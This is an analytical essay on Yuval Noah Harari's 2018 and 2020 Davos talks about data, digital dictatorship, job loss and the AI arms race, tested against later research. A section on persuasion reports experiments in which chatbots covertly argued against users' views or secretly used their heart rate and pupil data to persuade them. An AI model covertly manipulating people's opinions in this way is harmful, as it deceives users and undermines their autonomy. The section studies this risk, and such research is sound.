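# Yuval Noah Harari's Davos talks of 2018 and 2020 on AI arms races, data colonies and digital dictatorship

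## What Harari said at Davos in 2018 and 2020

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who wrote the bestsellers *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. In January 2018 and January 2020 he spoke at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum (WEF) in Davos, Switzerland, about what data and artificial intelligence (AI) might do to politics, work and the human species. In the first talk, "Will the Future Be Human?", he argued that whoever controls data will control the future of life, and that nobody yet knows how to regulate its ownership. In the second, "How to Survive the 21st Century", he described disruptive technology as a threat on a par with nuclear war and ecological collapse, and urged governments to agree on common rules.

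Harari, born in 1976, trained as a medievalist and military historian and wrote his 2002 Oxford doctorate on the memoirs of Renaissance soldiers. He then taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where an undergraduate lecture course became *Sapiens* (2011 in Hebrew, 2014 in English). *Homo Deus*, about the human future, followed in 2016. According to Yalta European Strategy, a conference organiser that hosted him, his books had sold more than 20 million copies by the end of 2018; the World Economic Forum's biographical page *Yuval Noah Harari* now gives a figure above 50 million. He is a historian, not a computer scientist or a biologist, and in both talks he compared a change he expected with changes that had already happened.

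Harari's listeners had unusual power over the things he was talking about. The World Economic Forum is a Swiss-based organisation whose January meeting, known as Davos, brings together heads of government, ministers, central figures in finance and the chief executives of large companies. On 24 January 2018, the day of his first talk, the US treasury secretary gave a press conference, a member of the Chinese Politburo set out his country's economic policy, and Jack Ma, the chairman of the online retailer Alibaba, sat on a panel about e-commerce, according to the Forum's live blog (World Economic Forum, 2018). In his talk that afternoon, Harari mentioned Alibaba together with the secret police.

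### The 2018 talk and the ownership of data

Harari spoke at 15:15, introduced by Gillian Tett, then US managing editor of the *Financial Times*. The recording on the World Economic Forum's session page, *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018), runs just under half an hour. *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum* (Danaylov, 2018) places the talk in the main Congress Hall, between the speeches of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. It also calls the talk Harari's Davos debut, but he had spoken at the 2016 meeting. Merkel had touched on the same worry as Harari. *Data doom* (Lloyd Parry, 2018), written for the news agency AFP, quotes her on the danger of being too slow "while we are still asking who really owns our data".

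Harari opened by saying that people now alive are probably among the last generations of Homo sapiens. Within a century or two, he said, the Earth will belong to beings that differ from us more than we differ from Neanderthals or chimpanzees. He expected these beings to come from people learning to engineer bodies, brains and minds, not from evolution. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity*, the fullest written account of the talk, reports that he called engineered bodies, brains and minds the main product of this century's economy.

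Harari said that for most of history land was the most important asset, and control of it divided people into aristocrats and commoners. Machinery then replaced land, and control of it divided people into capitalists and workers. Data is now replacing machinery, he said, and if too few people hold too much of it, humanity will divide into separate species.

Harari argued that data can do what land never did because it makes it possible to "hack humans", by which he meant knowing people well enough, through data, to predict and manipulate their feelings and choices. The KGB could follow a Soviet citizen everywhere, but it lacked the computing power and biological knowledge to work out what that citizen was thinking and feeling. Machine learning now supplies the computing power. Biology supplies the knowledge, through what Harari called the big insight of the modern life sciences, that "organisms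 are algorithms", meaning that feelings and choices are the output of biochemical processes that science is learning to decipher. Biometric sensors connect the two by turning measurements of the body, such as heart rate, blood pressure and brain activity, into biometric data that a computer can store and analyse. Harari used himself as an example. He came to terms with being gay only at 21, after years of denial, and said that a system tracking where his eyes went on a screen could have detected it long before he did.

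Harari then turned from hacking to digital dictatorship, by which he means a regime that monitors everyone all the time and uses the data to control them. In 2018 he based his warning on how efficiently different systems process information. Democracies spread information and decisions across many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. Spreading them out worked better in the twentieth century, and Harari considered this a main reason why democracies did better than their rivals. AI might reverse that advantage, since a central system able to process all the data may benefit from having it in one place. He presented this as a possibility that depends on whether democracy can adapt.

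Harari then raised a more radical possibility, that control of data might let an elite re-engineer life itself. Intelligent design would then replace natural selection after four billion years. *How to hack a human 101*, in The Sociable, quotes him as calling this "our intelligent design and our clouds", meaning cloud computing. Life might also move beyond organic chemistry. Harari had already made this case in a lecture recorded in the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), and in October 2017 he had told People's Daily Online that bodies, brains and minds would be the main products of the future economy.

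This is the weakest step in the talk. Harari argued that once you can hack something, you can usually engineer it too. That is roughly true of computers, because intruders can rewrite the code they read. It is much less true of animals. A wristband can detect anger without revealing how to engineer a calmer person. TechTalks filled the gap with gene editing, but that is a separate technology, which relies far more on genetic data and laboratory work than on a record of which videos somebody watched. The physicist Gleiser (2018), in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*, doubted that anyone could monitor the brain's roughly 85 billion neurons and the trillions of synapses between them, and expected science to produce an incomplete map at best. He added that governments and companies could do a great deal of damage even with an incomplete map. His objection is therefore strong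 against the idea of designing creatures from scratch but weak against the idea of digital dictatorship. Gleiser also found Harari vague on timing, with answers that ranged from decades to perhaps a century.

These arguments led Harari to the legal question of who should own data. Societies have rules for owning land and machines, but he said data is harder to regulate because it is "everywhere and nowhere" at once and anyone who has it can copy it. In his view, companies already held too much, and nationalising the data would curb them but give the state what a digital dictatorship needs. He also thought politicians who could offer no meaningful vision of the future should not be trusted with the future of life. He saw neither companies nor the state as a safe owner, and he proposed no alternative. He called on scientists, philosophers, lawyers and even poets to take up the question, and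 warned against expecting quick answers.

Harari's point that data is easy to copy weakens his argument more than he allowed. When one lord holds a field, nobody else can plough it, but a hospital, an insurer and a ministry can all hold the same medical record at once. This makes data hard to regulate, but it also makes data a poorer match for land, his starting comparison, because easy copying works against monopoly. If data still accumulates in a few hands, the explanation must lie in who has the sensors, users and computers, and a law about ownership would not obviously affect any of these.

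TechTalks regretted that Harari had not discussed returning data to the people it describes. His own expectations suggest that this would settle little. According to Gleiser, he thought people might well give up their biometric data willingly, for better health care or for some service a company offered. People who owned their data would be free to sell it, and the important issue would then be what the buyer may do with it, which the word "ownership" describes poorly.

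The detailed accounts of this talk do not include three phrases that people now associate with Harari at Davos: "the useless class", "data colonies" and "the AI arms race". He did say that people fear irrelevance, and that this is far worse than exploitation, but that was on a panel that morning called "Putting Jobs Out of Work". In the talk itself, he came closer to the idea of an arms race. *The new goal of technological elites is our brain*, a blog post in very rough translation, reports him saying towards the end that no government will want to fall behind in surveillance unless there is a global agreement. If the translation is accurate on this point, he had the reasoning in 2018 but had not yet developed it.

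### The 2020 talk and its three threats

Harari also gave the second address in the Congress Hall. The World Economic Forum's recording, *How to survive the 21st century with Yuval Noah Harari* (2020), lasts 24 minutes. Sources differ by a day on the date. The photo caption in the published text, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020), gives Thursday 23 January. The Sociable's *Hackable humans can become godlike or fall to digital dictators* (2020), published on the 23rd, says he spoke on Wednesday, the 22nd.

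Harari also debated with Ren Zhengfei, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, that week. The World Economic Forum's *'The US should be proud of Huawei,' hackable humans* (2020) summarised the session. It took place before the address, since The Sociable's *Tech arms race 'will give corporations, governments the ability to hack'* (2020) reported on it on 21 January. Because Harari spoke at both, press quotations from that week may not come from the address. Axios' *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race* (2020), for instance, quoted him on how "the arms race logic takes over", a line that does not occur in the published address.

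In that address, Harari said humanity faces three existential challenges: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. He thought the first two were familiar enough to need no explanation and spent most of his time on the third, moving from the economy to politics, philosophy and finally biology.

He began by saying that automation would destroy jobs in repeated waves. People who could not keep retraining would form a useless class, with no value to the economic and political system, however much their friends and families value them. He said the same inequality could open up between countries because of the AI arms race, in which each state or company develops AI faster and with fewer limits because it fears that rivals will. He said the United States and China led this race, and most other countries risked bankruptcy or becoming data colonies, which lose their independence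 because foreigners hold their data and their AI.

In 2020, Harari then turned to digital dictatorship, saying less than in 2018 about the efficiency of central planning and more about the technique of control. He summarized the technique as B x C x D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. He illustrated it with a North Korea in which everyone must wear a biometric bracelet, an example he had also used in 2018.

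Harari also argued that even without a dictator, authority may pass from people to algorithms because people will let it. Facebook's algorithm already shows billions of users what is new, and Amazon's recommends what to buy; later systems might decide who gets a loan, whom to marry, or whether the central bank should raise interest rates. Here he most feared a loss of understanding. He said that perhaps one person in a hundred understands the financial system today, and that in a couple of decades nobody will. He gave no source for either figure, and the second is a guess. But his concern does not depend on them, since voters cannot judge a policy that no official can explain. He called the condition "philosophical bankruptcy": politicians, who once lacked the means to carry out philosophers' ideas, were gaining those means when philosophers had run short of ideas.

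Harari then returned to re-engineered life. In 2018 he had worried about who would get the upgrades, and that humanity would split between those who did and those who didn't. In 2020 he worried about which traits the upgrades would favour. Armies, companies and governments want intelligence and discipline but have less use for compassion, artistic sensitivity or spiritual depth, so they might breed these out by neglect. This scenario assumes less than the earlier one because it doesn't require a new species, only that institutions keep their current priorities and acquire better tools for pursuing them, though those tools are still hypothetical.

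In 2018 Gleiser complained that Harari treated the future he described as more or less a done deal. In 2020 Harari said outright that he was describing possibilities and that technology is never deterministic, since the same industrial machinery had served fascist, communist and liberal societies. This disclaimer fits a little awkwardly with his statements in the same text about what "will" happen to jobs and to the understanding of finance. But he needed it for the appeal for action that followed, which would make no sense if the outcome were fixed.

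In 2020 Harari appealed for global cooperation, leaving out the question of who owns data, with which he had ended his 2018 talk. He argued that no nation can regulate AI or bioengineering alone, because each will say that it would rather not build killer robots but can't trust its rivals to hold back. Whoever wins such a race, he said, "the loser will be humanity". He denied that cooperation required a world government or the end of nationalism. His example was the football World Cup, where France and Croatia can compete fiercely only because they accept the same rules. He cited the decades of relative peace since the World Wars as evidence that countries can also bind themselves in more serious matters. War between France and Germany, for example, had become hard even to imagine. He compared the order behind that peace to a house that everybody lives in and nobody repairs.

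### Telling Davos that it would be watched

Much of the talk about technology at Davos is techno-optimism, the view that new technology will on balance solve more problems than it creates and needs little political restraint. C. Vijayakumar, head of the Indian IT company HCL Technologies, expressed a mild form of this view on the 2018 jobs panel. He told the audience that in the technology sector "the wolf is not going to come", because firms could not find enough skilled people to hire.

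Early in the 2020 talk, Harari granted that the promises of technology are "certainly real", and he later said that the power to hack humans could provide much better health care. But he attacked the assumption that the people in the hall would be the ones to enjoy these benefits. He reminded them that Stalin's state watched the communist elite more closely than anyone else, and said that future surveillance regimes would also watch people more closely the higher their rank. "Just ask Jeff Bezos," he added, and advised his listeners not to open suspicious WhatsApp messages from princes. News had broken that week that the Amazon founder's phone had apparently been compromised after a message from the Saudi crown prince's account.

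This was shrewd persuasion because it appealed to executives' and ministers' self-interest instead of asking them to make sacrifices on moral grounds. But it seems inconsistent with the 2018 talk, in which a tiny elite would own the data and redesign itself into a higher species. The two talks can be reconciled if "elite" means different people in each. A handful of people at the centre of the system might gain everything, while the ministers, generals and chief executives just below them become the people they have most reason to fear. Most of a Davos audience would be in the second group, though some, especially the owners of the largest data companies, might understandably have placed themselves in the first.

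## Can data be used to "hack" people and sustain a dictatorship?

Harari said in 2020 that the defining equation of this century might be B x C x D = AHH, in which the ability to hack humans (AHH) is the product of biological knowledge (B), computing power (C) and data (D). He did not say why he multiplied the factors instead of adding them, but his remarks on the secret police suggest a reason. In his view, the Gestapo and the KGB could not have hacked millions of people, because they had informers and extensive files but almost no computing power and little biological knowledge. If the factors were added, the files alone would give both agencies a substantial ability to hack people, whereas multiplying by two factors near zero keeps the result near zero.

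In this formula, data is a record of what people do and what happens in their bodies. Computing power lets an analyst compare one person's record with millions of others. Biological knowledge lets the analyst interpret a signal, for instance by judging whether a fast pulse is a sign of anger. None of the three has a unit of measurement, so the formula is a slogan, meaning that a shortage of any one limits the ability to hack people. It overstates the need for biology. In its explanation of the 2018 talk, TechTalks described companies that match a person's data against the profiles of millions of other people and look for shared patterns. A shop can predict a customer's next purchase this way without knowing anything about the brain. Biology is essential for inferring a feeling from a pulse, and scientists have criticized the formula on this point.

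Harari described a path that leads from predicting our feelings and decisions to manipulating them, and finally to making decisions for us. A system that can detect anger may not be able to calm or inflame it. But people could still hand their decisions over to AI even if prediction and manipulation both turn out to work badly. Harari wrote more about this last stage in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an essay he published in *The Atlantic* between the two talks. He wrote that people who rely on Google for answers lose some of their ability to find information themselves, and he expected students to let AI choose what they study. He also imagined Anna Karenina asking Siri whether to leave her husband.

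### The anger behind the applause

Harari gives an example of prediction in which every North Korean wears a bracelet that measures blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity around the clock. A citizen hears the leader speak on the radio, claps and smiles, but is angry. The bracelet detects the anger, and the citizen is in the gulag the next day. In the *Atlantic* version, the citizen looks at a picture of Kim Jong Un, and the telltale signs are higher blood pressure and more activity in the amygdala. The amygdala reading is fanciful for a bracelet, because the amygdala lies deep in the brain and researchers observe it with scanners or implanted electrodes.

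Gleiser doubted that the brain could be completely mapped, because no instrument can detect what lies outside its range of precision. He conceded that the imagined bracelet, which he called "a lie-detector on steroids", could do harm without such a map. He also hoped that customers would punish companies that behave badly, which might help in a market but would not protect people in North Korea.

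The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan raised a more basic objection in her 2022 *Current Affairs* article "The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari". She argued that more precise instruments would not help, because bodily signals do not reveal an emotion without context. An old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster. She thought the same was true of faces, and quoted the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who says that facial movements have no inherent emotional meaning "to be read like words on a page". Narayanan concluded that nobody has built, and perhaps nobody ever will build, a system that can infer what a person feels at a given moment.

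Recent experiments mostly support her, although they show that the signals carry some information. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which people watched video clips chosen to produce particular emotions. With four classes of emotion, the best models were right 51.1% of the time using the skin's electrical conductance and 47.6% using the heart's electrical activity. Random guessing among four equally common classes would be right 25% of the time.

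Results look better when the categories are coarser. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of model on 19 public datasets of skin and pulse signals, asking only whether a person was highly aroused and whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. Models trained on one type of dataset and tested on another reached F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.81. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses.) Those scores are high enough to worry about, but the categories don't suit the bracelet's purpose, because anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly arousing. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could not distinguish North Koreans who are furious with the leader from those who are terrified of him and pose no threat.

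Performance falls again outside the laboratory. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026), in *Take it Personally*, collected four weeks of smartwatch data from 48 people in daily life. They trained a model on unlabelled pulse recordings from 22 of them and tested it on 24 others, who had reported at 3,066 moments whether they had just felt an intense emotion. The model had learned something about pulses, since it did almost five times as well as the baselines at telling whether a person was physically active. But it failed to beat even naive baselines at detecting intense emotion in people it had never seen. Kunc and colleagues suspect that many laboratory models learn to recognise the film clip or the task rather than what the subject felt. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) also describes a large loss of accuracy on new people, because bodies respond to the same emotion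 in different ways.

The smartwatch model improved when Kunc and colleagues gave it some of the wearer's own earlier data, and a government that makes everyone wear a bracelet for years would have plenty of that. But the model also needed the wearer's honest answers about what they had felt. A North Korean who is asked whether yesterday's speech made him angry has a strong reason to lie, unlike the volunteers in Poland, and a model trained on his answers would learn to associate his pulse with false answers. The police could use denunciations or later arrests as labels instead, but the model would then learn whom the police suspect. This seems to me a harder problem for Harari's scenario than the number of neurons in the brain, because better sensors would not help solve it.

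Cameras would not easily solve this problem. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction*, a 2025 review, cites an algorithm that sorts faces into seven emotional states with up to 89% accuracy. But a system that classifies a smile as happiness would misclassify someone who applauds with a forced smile, and the bracelet is supposed to detect that pretense.

### What an accurate bracelet would get wrong

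Suppose, using invented figures, that all of this is solved. A country has 25 million people, of whom 1%, or 250,000, are hostile to the regime. Its bracelet flags 90% of the hostile people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which is far better than anything in the studies above. It catches 225,000 hostile people and misses 25,000, but it also flags 1,237,500 loyal people. Only about 15% of the people it flags are hostile.

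This happens because 99 people in 100 are loyal, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. Testing people repeatedly would help if the errors were random. If the police acted only on people flagged at two separate speeches, they would have 202,500 hostile suspects and about 62,000 loyal ones, so roughly 77% of their suspects would be hostile. But the errors would probably not be random, because someone with an anxious temperament or a heart condition might trigger the bracelet every time the radio came on.

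A democratic court could not convict anybody on a 15% chance of guilt, but a dictator might still find the bracelet useful. It has cut the list of people to investigate from 25 million to under 1.5 million, and a person on the list is about 15 times as likely to be hostile as a person picked at random. Informers and interrogators can then investigate the people on the list. The regime may also care little about punishing the innocent, and an arbitrary arrest frightens the neighbours as much as a deserved one. Above all, the bracelet doesn't have to work if people believe that it does. A citizen who thinks the state can detect his anger will avoid conversations that might provoke it. The main limit is that locking up a million supporters is expensive and tends to create enemies.

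Harari's own essay describes a real case from October 2017, when a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer on Facebook with the caption "Good morning". Software translated this as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him once they had found the mistake. Harari told the story to show how far surveillance already reached, but it also shows how readily officials will act on a software error. Narayanan likewise fears that if people accept Harari's claim that algorithms know us better than we know ourselves, they will let worthless systems decide who is employable and who is a security risk.

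### Changing minds

In the *Atlantic* essay, Harari warned that democratic politics would become "an emotional puppet show" once somebody could manipulate the human heart reliably, cheaply and at scale. He expected bots to identify our fears and cravings and exploit them. This was speculation at the time, but chatbots have since made it possible to test. They have proved persuasive, though for a reason he did not emphasise.

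*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised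 donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. This is worrying, but persuading people with a large number of claims, some of them false, is quite different from finding their secret fears.

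Personal data made messages only slightly more persuasive in two studies, although it should help a lot if persuasion worked by hacking people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models with 76,977 people. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points. Telling the model to concentrate on information increased it by 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that messages tailored to the recipient were hardly more persuasive than a single generic one.

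Harari could fairly reply that a party preference is not the kind of data he had in mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of his claim. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that secretly received their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations and not in others. Before learning about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without.

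These large effects are the best evidence so far that bodily signals can be used to persuade people. But the group was tiny and came from one university, and when Wei and colleagues gave the chatbot the signals, they also instructed it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It then asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which may have been enough to make it sound convincing. The results don't show that it read anybody's emotions correctly. A larger study would need to give the chatbot somebody else's heartbeat data and see whether the effect disappears.

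Harari's "puppet show" also requires that people not notice they are being manipulated, and here the evidence is much less favourable to him. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The covert chatbot had few opportunities because people do not often talk to a chatbot about economic policy, and it could not argue at length without revealing what it was doing.

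Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no real-world sign of the superhuman persuasion that the experiments had measured. Even in open conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later.

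I am less sure this reassurance applies to dictatorships. A state that controls the schools, the workplace and the only permitted chatbot can force people into an open argument and repeat it every month, before the effect wears off. It can also remove opposing views, which the people in these experiments were still free to read and hear. A state could do all this without biometric bracelets, and Harari later put more stress on language than on biometrics.

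### Does AI favour central control?

Harari argued that AI could help a dictatorship make better decisions, as well as watch and persuade its people. He sketched the argument at Davos in 2018 and gave it in full that October in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. He blamed the Soviet Union's bad decisions partly on its concentrating more information in one place than anyone could then process. He argued that AI removes that limit and learns better from more data, so a regime that ignores privacy and puts everything about a billion people in one database will get better algorithms than a country with partial records on a million. A state that made everyone hand over a DNA sequence and a medical history, for example, would in his view gain an immense lead in genetics. Concentrating information, once the main handicap of dictatorships, might therefore become their decisive advantage. He acknowledged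 that other technologies, such as blockchain, might have the opposite effect, but thought it was too early to tell.

The comparison is loaded, because the dictatorship has a thousand times as many people as well as fuller records. Democracies can also build huge databases, and some American companies already hold data on billions of users. The argument is strongest in genetics, where Harari applied it, because genes stay the same under surveillance, while people change their behaviour when they know who is watching.

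Autocrats have always struggled to find out what their subjects think, because honest complaint is dangerous. *Spirals of Delusion*, by the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), argues that machine learning looks to autocrats "like an answer to their prayers", since it seems to offer a way to learn whether people like what their rulers are doing without asking them. But the system learns from what frightened people say and do in public, and from records that officials have compiled to please their superiors. Its output therefore repeats the regime's own beliefs as though they were findings. The ruler takes this as confirmation, acts on it, and produces more data of the same kind. Farrell and colleagues expect this to undermine autocracies by feeding their fantasies at the expense of an accurate picture of the world. Democracies also suffer, through disinformation and biased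 algorithms, but their critics can point out mistakes without being arrested.

Neither more computing power nor more data from the same frightened people fixes this or changes whom a dictator chooses to listen to. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, formally models that choice. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power worse for him, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes a disastrous decision more likely. In the model, even a rational dictator ends up in an informational bubble. The model is not about AI, and neither it nor *Spirals of Delusion* measures what AI has done in an actual dictatorship. But a better database would not fix the weakness the model describes, because somebody still has to tell the ruler what the database contains.

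The bracelet matters more here than Harari noticed. If it could detect the anger behind the applause, fear would no longer hide public opinion from the ruler, and much of the objection from Farrell and colleagues would fall away. A dictator would know which policies people hated without holding an election. But emotion recognition fails on new people and lacks honest answers to train on, which weakens the case for efficient dictatorship as well as the case for reading minds. Even a working bracelet would show only that people were angry during the speech about grain, not what they wanted done about it.

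A dictatorship can survive without being efficient, however, as North Korea has for decades. Controlling people takes less information than governing them well. Harari wrote that Israeli forces could control about 2.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank with surprisingly few soldiers, because they could monitor phone calls, Facebook posts and journeys between cities. Software can identify a protest's organiser from such records without biometric data, and a government that uses it can stay in power for a long time despite terrible economic decisions.

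## Lost jobs, the AI arms race and data colonies

In the 2020 talk, Harari moved from inequality between classes to inequality between countries. He did not explain what connects them, but his examples suggest that it is the price of labour. Poor people and poor countries have usually sold cheap labour, and he expected automation to reduce its value. As a precedent, he cited the nineteenth century, when the few countries that industrialised first, such as Britain and Japan, went on to conquer and exploit most of the world.

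### The truck driver and the graduate

Harari asked his listeners to imagine a 50-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle. There are new jobs in designing software or teaching yoga to engineers, but the driver has to become a different sort of worker to get one. The new job then changes or vanishes too, because AI is "nowhere near its full potential", and he has to start again. The argument requires only that work changes faster than some people can retrain, not that jobs run out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of displaced workers retrain successfully each time and the rest never work again. One round leaves 10% of them out of work, and five rounds leave 41%.

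Harari did not explain in the talk why he considered irrelevance worse than exploitation, but the reason is probably bargaining power. A mine owner who exploits his miners still needs them, so they can strike, and a state that needs soldiers and taxpayers has a motive to keep them healthy and teach them to read. The ranking is doubtful as a claim about suffering, since an enslaved person would be unlikely to agree with it. It is more plausible as a claim about power, though pensioners don't fit it well. Most of them produce nothing for the market, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to touch their pensions. Losing economic value makes people politically useless only where their votes count for little, so the useless class is a greater danger in a dictatorship than in a working democracy.

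Truck drivers have turned out to be a poor example of the first workers to lose their jobs to AI. Aurora Innovation, a US company, announced in May 2025 that it had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. This was a start, but a tiny one in a country with more than two million heavy-truck drivers. The signs of trouble have appeared instead among young office workers.

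The most detailed evidence comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment from January 2021 to June 2026 at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. The firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any given month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups, using ratings of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. The economists concluded that AI had not caused widespread job losses.

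Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a base of 100). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing those they had. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as a help.

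Whether AI caused this is much less certain. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, accepted that young workers were in distress but called the diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates made firms everywhere more cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But they also admit that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that it shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They present the figures as a description and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

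France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, 8 October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and notes that the more a job can be done from home, the easier it is to automate. Yet fewer permanent contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that report heavy use of AI does not differ significantly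 from that at other firms.

Canadian evidence suggests that AI is not to blame for job losses. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Mehdi and Frenette for Statistics Canada, compared employment in jobs that AI might replace with employment in other jobs. Employment generally grew in both groups between November 2022 and December 2025, though Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of older trends, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the drop in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. According to the news site Head Topics (November 2026), youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests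 a cause that affects all young workers. The Bank of Canada, however, found that since 2019 unemployed people have had more difficulty getting work in highly exposed occupations, although workers in those occupations lose or leave their jobs about as often as anyone else.

Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes a study that used three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers especially vulnerable. Norway should be among the first places to show such an effect if AI use alone were enough to keep young people out of work, because 35% of its workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe.

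None of these countries has a useless class. In the American figures, 50-year-olds are keeping their jobs, which is the reverse of the age pattern Harari described. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people write down and teach in courses, and much worse at the tacit knowledge that comes from years of practice. If they are right, Harari's driver is in more trouble than Harari said. When the driver loses his job, he also loses the use of his tacit knowledge. Retraining gives him codified knowledge, and he enters the software industry as a beginner, the level at which hiring has fallen.

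Economists usually answer fears of permanent mass redundancy by pointing to two opposing effects, which DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, describes. AI replaces workers whose tasks it can do, but it also raises productivity, which can increase the demand for labour. Suppose AI lets one translator do the work of two, and competition halves the price. If customers then order three times as many translations, the number of translators grows by half. If they order only one and a half times as many, a quarter of the translators lose their jobs. But the lower price also leaves existing customers with money to spend on other things, and producing those things takes workers.

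Past waves of automation support this reply, because people could always move to work that the machines couldn't do. But it fails if AI can do the new work as well and as cheaply as people from the day that work appears. DG Trésor thinks the total effect can't be determined from existing studies, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI. The reply also concerns the number of jobs in a whole economy, and Harari had already conceded that new ones would appear. It doesn't show that a particular 50-year-old translator could get one of them.

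### Why rivals race

Harari expected governments to race to develop AI, even killer robots, because each would doubt that its rivals were holding back. He gave Axios a more everyday example in an interview that week. Some countries might let employers hire with an AI that analyses an applicant's entire life, while others reject it as stressful and discriminatory. If rejecting it put those countries at an economic disadvantage, their companies would press their governments to allow it. He called this a "race-to-the-bottom danger" and thought an arms race in AI almost guaranteed the worst outcomes for privacy.

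A small example with invented numbers shows when this reasoning holds. States A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI or race, and a higher number means a better outcome.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

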